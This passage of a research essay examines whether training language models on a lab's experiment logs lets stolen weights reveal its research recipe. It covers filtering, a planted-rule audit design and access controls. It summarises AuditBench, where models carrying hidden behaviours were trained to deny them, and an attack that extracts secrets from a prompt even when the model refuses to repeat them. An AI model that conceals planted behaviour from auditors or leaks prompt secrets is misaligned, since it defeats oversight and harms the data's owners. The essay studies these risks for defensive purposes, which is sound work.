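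The nearest-neighbour method finds the past changes most similar to the new one and uses their median gain as its prediction. It did badly with records from other environments because it compares the changes but not the recipes they modify. For example, it predicted that a variant of the optimiser Muon would help Nanochat, although Nanochat's recipe already used Muon.

Across all the changes tested in Nanochat, the nearest-neighbour ranking was slightly worse than random, with a correlation of −0.17. Claude Opus 5 could also take Nanochat's recipe into account, and it scored 0.71 with the same records and 0.57 without them. A model fine-tuned on logs could make the same mistake as the nearest-neighbour ranking if it learned that Muon helps without learning which recipes Muon had improved.

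When Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models in one pretraining environment, having the records mattered more than having the best model. The weakest model with records scored 0.64, and the strongest without them scored 0.62. More reasoning didn't make up for missing records. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 without records at its highest reasoning setting and 0.89 with them at its lowest. At least for predicting results in that environment, a thief would do better to steal the logs and use a public model than to steal a better model that had no access to them.

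A model would still be useful without logs. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict the effect of 269 ideas on eight Kaggle tasks without giving them any past records. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether an idea would help or hurt 82% of the time, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the real changes. But these predictions draw on general knowledge of machine learning, which a rival could get by paying for access to the same model.

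Programs other than language models can also use the logs. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, gave past runs to TabPFN, a general-purpose predictor for tables, without changing its weights. They compared it with NCPL, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on such runs. For models of familiar sizes, TabPFN predicted the final loss more accurately on both sets of runs in the comparison, including the runs behind the Step Law. For larger models, the results were mixed. TabPFN takes in new runs in seconds, whereas fine-tuning a language model takes tens to hundreds of hours on a graphics chip.

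TabPFN can't state a rule, but a language model can write one down from a laboratory's records. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent that does this. After each experiment, the agent writes a short lesson containing the finding, the conditions under which it applies and what it implies for later experiments. It stores these lessons in a library and looks them up before committing to an expensive run. On 25 machine learning topics, the agent scored 13.1% higher overall than the best earlier system.

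Wei and colleagues start each topic with an empty library, so the lessons don't yet accumulate into a general recipe. If a laboratory kept such a library for years, it would have a written playbook with the conditions included. None of it would be in the model's weights, but the library would be a small file that is easy to steal.

### When training on the records backfired

Predicting the result of a change is easier than thinking of a good change. As the previous section described, Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3.8 27B on 300 past proposals made its own proposals for ordinary language models worse. Putting the 300 experiments in its prompt instead made its proposals better.

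The table gives the average improvement from each model's proposals in real training runs. A negative number means the proposals made results worse on average. The figures for ordinary models and Qwen3 are in thousandths of a bit per byte. Those for diffusion models, which fill in masked words rather than write one token at a time, are in hundredths of a nat per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

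| Proposer | Ordinary models | Diffusion models | Qwen3, without Qwen3 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | −7.9 | −4.2 | 3.5 |
| Same, records in prompt | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Same, fine-tuned on 300 proposals | −12.2 | −3.1 | not tested |
| Same, fine-tuned on successful proposals | −23.0 | −3.7 | not tested |
| Same, reinforcement learning | 17.1 | 7.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 2.0 | 20.2 |
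| GPT-6-sol, records in prompt | 6.2 | 4.9 | 21.6 |

Putting records in the prompt didn't always help. For ordinary models, GPT-6-sol's average was slightly lower with 300 records than with none, and with 100 records it fell to −2.0. The 300 records did make its proposals more cautious, cutting the share that made things worse from 52.5% to 29.6%.

The failed fine-tuning doesn't rule out teaching a model from logs through its weights. Qwen trained on only 300 proposals, which the researchers had picked to cover many kinds of change, not because they expected them to work. Only 114 improved on the reference recipe. More importantly, the training rewarded Qwen for reproducing the text of each proposal and never for predicting its measured result. Qwen saw some earlier results in its prompt during training, but it could do well by copying the style of the proposals without learning which ones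 worked.

As a counterexample, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to pick the better of two research ideas. Its accuracy was only about 52% with related papers in the prompt and no fine-tuning, compared with 77% after fine-tuning. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also did no better than chance with related papers in its prompt. Training the model to predict outcomes, with twenty times as many examples, was far more effective than prompting it. This isn't quite a fair comparison either, because the prompt contained summaries of related papers and not the 6,000 comparisons used for training.

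Nobody seems to have compared a copy of a strong model trained on several thousand experiment records, including results, with another copy given the same records in its prompt. This test would settle the question for experiment logs, and Wang and colleagues suggest it as a next step. I expect the prompt to work better with a few hundred records and training to become more competitive with many thousands, but the evidence for this comes mostly from grammars, invented procedures and pairs of research ideas.

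### How the lesson got into the weights anyway

Reinforcement learning gave the best results in all three columns of the table. During this training, Qwen wrote about 25,000 proposals, and the research world model, GPT-6-sol with real experiment records in its prompt, scored them. Lin and colleagues ran only 200 real experiments, 100 before training and 100 during it. The whole process cost about $56,000, and they estimate that running every proposal would have cost over $16 million.

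The skill carried over to a model family that Qwen had not practised on. When the researchers removed all Qwen3 records and tasks from training, the average gain on Qwen3 models fell only from 67.6 to 53.7. Without reinforcement learning, Qwen's gain with records in the prompt fell from 31.3 to 3.0 when the Qwen3 records were left out. Records in the prompt seem to help mostly with closely related set-ups, while practice against a well-informed predictor taught Qwen something more general.

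The evidence for this is limited. The Qwen3 test had only 12 starting points, on two small models. Qwen3 also accounts for much of the trained proposer's average gain on ordinary models. Without it, the gain was 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, the trained proposer made results slightly worse on average and did worse than GPT-6-sol with records in every case.

Some of what Qwen learned was probably GPT-6-sol's general knowledge, but in one case training put a lesson from the records into Qwen's weights. The initial records contained no experiments that changed how many tokens NanoChat processes between updates, and GPT-6-sol wrongly predicted that one such change would help. At first, about 30% of Qwen's training proposals for NanoChat included this change. The researchers then ran seven proposals with the change, and five made the model worse. Once these results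 were in GPT-6-sol's prompt, it began to predict that the change would hurt, and the share of proposals that included it eventually fell to 8%. In a comparison run where GPT-6-sol kept only the original records, the share rose to 79%.

Qwen also learned a condition like the one in the Muon case. For an optimiser of the same type, the predicted gains were positive on OLMo-3, another family of models, and negative on NanoChat. The optimiser's share of Qwen's proposals rose from 7% to 78% on OLMo-3 and fell to zero on NanoChat. In real runs, it usually helped on OLMo-3 and did serious damage on NanoChat, as predicted. Lin and colleagues didn't ask Qwen to explain the difference, so it is unclear whether Qwen could state the condition or only act on it.

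Someone who stole Qwen's weights would get these preferences without the records behind them. The tests did give Qwen a few earlier results from the task being tested, but a thief could produce such results by running some experiments.

### Why a laboratory might use both

A laboratory that puts logs in the prompt may later want their benefits without the long prompt. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a standard method for this, context distillation, which trains a model to answer without the documents as it would have answered with them. Saving money alone is a weak reason to distill logs for experiment forecasts, because Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring 16 proposed changes with Claude Opus 5 costs about $6.30, or 5% of the cost of a typical experiment in their collection. Distillation would make more sense for a model that uses the logs constantly, such as an agent that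 writes training code all day.

Even then, the laboratory would have reason to keep the original logs available. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that what a model learns in its weights can be specific to the task it trained on, while retrieving the original experience lets it use details that didn't matter for that task. A model trained to predict final losses might not retain a brief instability in one run. If an engineer later asked about instabilities, the model could still find this one in the log, but someone who stole only the weights would have no log to search.

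Lin and colleagues' method also makes it harder to tell which models contain a laboratory's secrets. A developer could truthfully say it never trained a model to reproduce its logs, even though a predictor with access to those logs had scored every proposal the model made in training. To know what stolen weights might reveal, the developer would have to track what the predictor had read as well as the documents the model trained on.

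## Does leaving the written recipe out of the training data protect it, and how could a developer check?

A developer that leaves its written recipe out of the training data is relying on data filtering, which means removing chosen text before a model trains on it. Most research on filtering concerns dangerous knowledge, and filtering worked well in those experiments, but they removed nearly everything on the dangerous topic. A developer that trains a model on its logs keeps the evidence from which the model could infer the recipe.

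### What filtering achieves

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text related to biological weapons and some without it. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the removed topic. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

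O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. They suspect that a real attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text to train on. This would be even harder for someone trying to restore a missing research recipe, because nobody has published the recipe.

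Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that learned biology but not medicine by removing individual tokens from the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

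They also compared two ways of hiding a token. A developer can delete it, or leave it in the document but skip it, which means not training the model to predict it. Skipping protects less, because the model still reads the token while learning to predict what comes next. Retraining the largest model to know medicine took about four times as much text after deletion as after skipping. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use this effect to teach models to recognise toxic text without learning to write it. So if an engineer's comment in a log states the halving rule, the developer needs to delete the comment, not just skip it.

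### The evidence that stays behind

The main experiments in these studies didn't test whether a model could infer missing knowledge from hints in the remaining documents, which is the concern raised by *Connecting the Dots*. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts in biology, and a filter that discards a whole topic removes most of the hints along with the facts. To do the same for its recipe, a developer would have to discard every document that discusses learning rates, including the logs. These results are therefore good evidence for withholding the logs, but they provide little evidence about whether withholding only the playbook would work.

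Rathi and Radford note that their filter looks for text containing medical knowledge, but that text without any can also improve a model's medical ability. Experiment logs are an extreme case, because an entry can be evidence for a rule without resembling a statement of it. A filter trained to recognise sentences from the playbook would let Run 0417 through.

Filters also miss some documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. The filter's effect weakened quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past it. A laboratory's records would be hard to filter perfectly, because engineers quote results in chat messages and code comments as well as in logs.

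### What developers have disclosed

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model, lists duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal data among what its developer filtered, but also gives no figures. These filters are meant to prevent harm to the public, and a developer protecting its own secrets would need different ones.

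Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its Claude models now write much of it. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure is evidence that Claude works on the company's code, but not that Anthropic trains Claude on that code or on its experiment logs. It is reasonable to guess that developers train on such records, since they show exactly the work that developers want their models to do, but this is conjecture.

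*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) provides better evidence of how much a developer values this kind of information. In it, METR, an outside evaluator, estimated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing spent on training in each area, benchmark scores of internal models, and interviews with staff.

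Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report.

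So Anthropic believes that a rival could benefit from reading an evaluator's account of its research. A model that could state the rules behind the individual experiments would presumably be at least as sensitive as that account. But the redactions show only what the company considers valuable, not that any Claude model has learned it.

### Planting a rule

A developer can partly check this by questioning a model trained on the logs and a copy trained without them, then counting the playbook lines that only the log-trained model gets right. A correct answer wouldn't prove that the model had inferred the rule, because somebody may have quoted the playbook in a code comment that the filter missed. The developer can avoid this problem by testing with an invented rule, since it can make sure that no document states that rule.

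Suppose the developer generates several thousand log entries in the style of Run 0417, with losses that follow this formula:

$$L = L_0(w) + 0.05\left(\log_2 \frac{\eta}{\eta^*(w)}\right)^2 + \varepsilon$$

Here $w$ is the width of the network, $\eta$ is the learning rate in the entry, $\eta^*(w)$ is the best learning rate at that width, $L_0(w)$ is the lowest loss, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Doubling or halving the learning rate from its best value raises the loss by 0.05. When the width doubles, the best learning rate doubles in the first set of logs and falls to a quarter in another. Both rules contradict the halving rule, which a model might know from public papers.

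| Width | Doubling rule | Quartering rule | Halving rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2,048 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 4,096, kept out of training | 0.008 | 0.000125 | 0.0005 |

Every sweep should use the same nine learning rates, from 0.0000625 to 0.016, at every width. Real sweeps tend to cluster around the value that engineers expect to be best, so the settings alone could reveal the rule. The developer should also fit an ordinary regression to the entries before training any model. If the regression can't recover the rule, the logs don't determine it, and a model's failure to state it wouldn't show whether the model can infer a rule from logs.

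The developer then trains copies of one model with the same starting weights, number of documents and training settings. One copy gets the doubling logs, another gets the quartering logs, and a third gets the doubling logs with the losses shuffled at random among runs of the same width. The shuffled logs contain the same numbers as the doubling logs, but the learning rate is now unrelated to the loss.

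The shuffled copy shows how often a model would state the doubling rule without evidence, by luck or because the question hints at the answer. If this copy does well, something other than the results reveals the rule. But this control isn't enough on its own, because training on meaningless results might make a model worse at answering any question about experiments. The quartering copy was trained on logs that are just as orderly, so comparing against it rules out the possibility that a model will answer "doubles" after training on any consistent set of logs.

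Write $p(D \mid Q)$ for the share of answers in which the copy trained on quartering logs states the doubling rule, and define the other three shares in the same way. A suitable score is

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(D \mid D) - p(D \mid Q) + p(Q \mid Q) - p(Q \mid D)\right].$$

Suppose the doubling copy states the doubling rule 40% of the time and the quartering rule 5% of the time, while the quartering copy states the quartering rule 30% of the time and the doubling rule 10% of the time. The score is then ½(0.40 − 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.05), or 0.275. A model that gives the same answers whichever logs it was trained on scores zero. This method applies the shuffled-question baseline of *Connecting the Dots* to whole models. The developer should train several copies on each set of logs, because results can vary considerably between training runs.

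### Three scores, not one

The test should score prediction, recognition and free statement separately, because a combined score would hide what a thief could get by asking. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, for example, models learned to play a simple grid game through reinforcement learning but couldn't explain their moves.

To test prediction, the developer asks the model for the loss at each of the nine learning rates at width 4,096, which was not in any copy's training data, and checks which rate has the lowest predicted loss. To test recognition, the developer has the model choose among several rules, including the halving rule, listed in random order. To test free statement, the developer asks the model how the learning rate should change with width. If the answer is vague, the developer can check it by giving it to another model that has had no access to the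 logs and having that model predict the runs at width 4,096.

The developer can then make the rule harder, for example by having the best learning rate depend on both width and batch size, or by reversing the rule when a batch exceeds a million tokens. If the rule reverses, the developer should give the condition its own score, because Gemma could follow a conditional rule without being able to state it. The hardest version would use a combination of measurements that has no name. Planting a rule about an invented setting would also help, because a model's knowledge of real learning rates may interfere with learning the doubling rule. The test would then understate how easily the model learns rules that don't contradict the literature.

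The share of logs in the training data matters too, since a real training set would contain much other text. A developer could keep the same log entries and add ordinary text until the entries make up 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the tokens. If it removed entries instead, it couldn't tell whether a lower score came from the smaller share or from having less evidence. Testing the effect of the number of entries needs a separate experiment that holds the share constant.

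Three sets of logs, four shares (including logs alone) and three copies of each make 36 training runs. Planting the simple and complicated rules together, each about a different setting, keeps that number from growing. A developer could start with a small model to find mistakes in the design, but a reassuring result from a small model isn't enough, because GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at stating rules.

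A developer shouldn't plant false rules about real settings in a model that its researchers use, since the model might give them bad advice. A rule about an invented setting would do little harm and would show whether the actual training process, with all its other data, lets the model state something it has only inferred. The rule would also help reveal a leak, because a rival's model that stated it would probably have learned it from the stolen material.

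### Asking in the right way

A model may have learned the planted rule but not state it when asked an ordinary question. Auditing research, which searches models for hidden behaviour, offers a precedent for handling this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models. They used documents describing the behaviour in half of the set-ups, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues (2025), and conversations demonstrating it in the other half. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

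An AI agent then questioned each model without knowing what the researchers had planted. It could make ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write the openings of many different texts, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. A developer could do the same with the opening of an imaginary guide for new staff that breaks off just before the advice on learning rates.

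The audits succeeded much less often on models that had learned from demonstrations. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on up to 86.6% of attempts when the models had learned from descriptions, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared when models had learned from demonstrations and were then trained more strongly to hide the behaviour. Logs are closer to demonstrations than to descriptions, so a failed audit of a log-trained model is weak evidence that the model can't state the rule. On the other hand, a developer wouldn't normally have trained its model to hide a planted rule.

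With ten guesses at a question about learning rates, an agent could list every plausible rule. The developer should therefore allow one guess, or have the agent audit the shuffled copy too and subtract its success rate on that copy. The agent also shouldn't know the rule, since a person who knows the answer can easily put hints in the questions.

The developer should then test the model as a thief would, including by training it further. Plunkett and colleagues greatly improved their models' reports with only 50 correct examples. If the logs contain 20 planted rules, the developer can train the model to state 10 of them and test it on the other 10. A low score after this training is much more reassuring than one before it, although a thief might find a better method later.

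### Withholding the logs

Leaving the logs out of training gives the strongest protection if the weights are stolen, as long as the filter works and no other record reveals the same results. The main drawback is worse predictions, which the developer can largely avoid by putting relevant logs in the prompt. The model may also lose some general ability, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models trained for long enough benefit even from text that looks poor. This loss is probably minor, however, because logs would be a tiny part of most pretraining data.

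A developer also has to decide what counts as a log. When an agent runs an experiment, its transcript may contain the settings, code and result. If the developer trains a later model on transcripts of successful work, perhaps to make a better coding agent, that model could learn about the experiments even if a file-type filter had removed all the log files.

### Supplying them on request

If a program retrieves logs only when someone needs them, it can check who is asking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could similarly give a filtered model access to a database of dangerous knowledge only when it is serving trusted users. Their filtered models could use such knowledge well when it was in the prompt. This ability makes the arrangement useful, but it also helps an attacker who can supply the text.

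The program has to remove restricted information before the model reads the prompt. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) shows why, although it is about fiction. Models playing a character often used facts that the character couldn't know. Asking a model to first list what the character knew helped only when the list was correct, and the lists often included things the character had not heard. When a program removed everything the character couldn't observe from the prompt, the leak fell from 60.7 percentage points to zero on average in the open models. Telling a model to use another team's logs without revealing them would probably also be unreliable.

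Secrets in the prompt can leak even when the model refuses to repeat them. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that harmless-looking answers carry some information about a secret. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning recovered complete US Social Security numbers from agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general rule might be harder to extract than a nine-digit number, but it might also show up in more answers, because it affects every piece of advice the model gives. People who aren't allowed to read a log therefore shouldn't be able to question a model that has it in its prompt, and an agent with logs in its prompt shouldn't write code for an outside customer.

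The database could also be stolen, and the thief would then have the original runs, without the errors a model would make in recalling them. Supplying logs on request still helps because the developer can encrypt them, divide them by team and record every access, which it can't do for individual facts in a model's weights.

### Splitting them between models

A developer could train one model on the pretraining team's logs and another on the reinforcement learning team's, so that someone who stole either model would get only part of the recipe. But neither model could learn rules that depend on both sets of logs. Those rules may be among the most useful, because the company's own staff are least likely to have noticed them.

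Splitting also protects less against someone who steals every model. Suppose three models were each trained on sweeps at a different width. None of them could have inferred the halving rule, but a thief could ask each for the best learning rate at its width, get 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, and quickly work out the rule.

A developer can also confine some knowledge to one part of a model. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network and let marked documents change only that part. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which removes much of what the model learned from those documents. They tested this on biology, using a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The method balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than filtering did, but it slowed general training by 6%. It also handled labelling errors better, because biology documents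 mistakenly left unmarked still changed mostly the reserved part.

A laboratory could mark its logs in this way, use the complete model internally and give customers the version without the reserved part. This would protect the recipe if someone stole the customer version, but the complete model would still need as much protection as before. No one has shown that the method can confine a rule to the reserved part when the model infers that rule from thousands of documents. A developer could check this using the test with planted rules, by questioning the model before and after removing the reserved part.

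### Guarding the weights like the logs

A developer that trains on its logs without dividing them can treat the resulting weights as a copy of the recipe. This keeps any benefit from the training but makes the model harder to use. Every machine that runs the model must hold the weights, and a company that uses the model for most of its research will want many of these machines. The company then has to protect each one as it would its full collection of logs, and it can't move the model to a cheaper or less secure data centre when it runs short of chips.

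Employees can question the model without stealing its files, so guarding the files isn't enough either. If a company lets each team see only its own logs but lets everyone use a model trained on all of them, an employee might get another team's results by asking. The company would have to restrict the model to people allowed to see all the logs, who might be very few, or accept that keeping the logs separate no longer protects much. It could train the model to refuse such questions, but that would at best stop people who have no access to the weights, and some of them would probably find a way around it.
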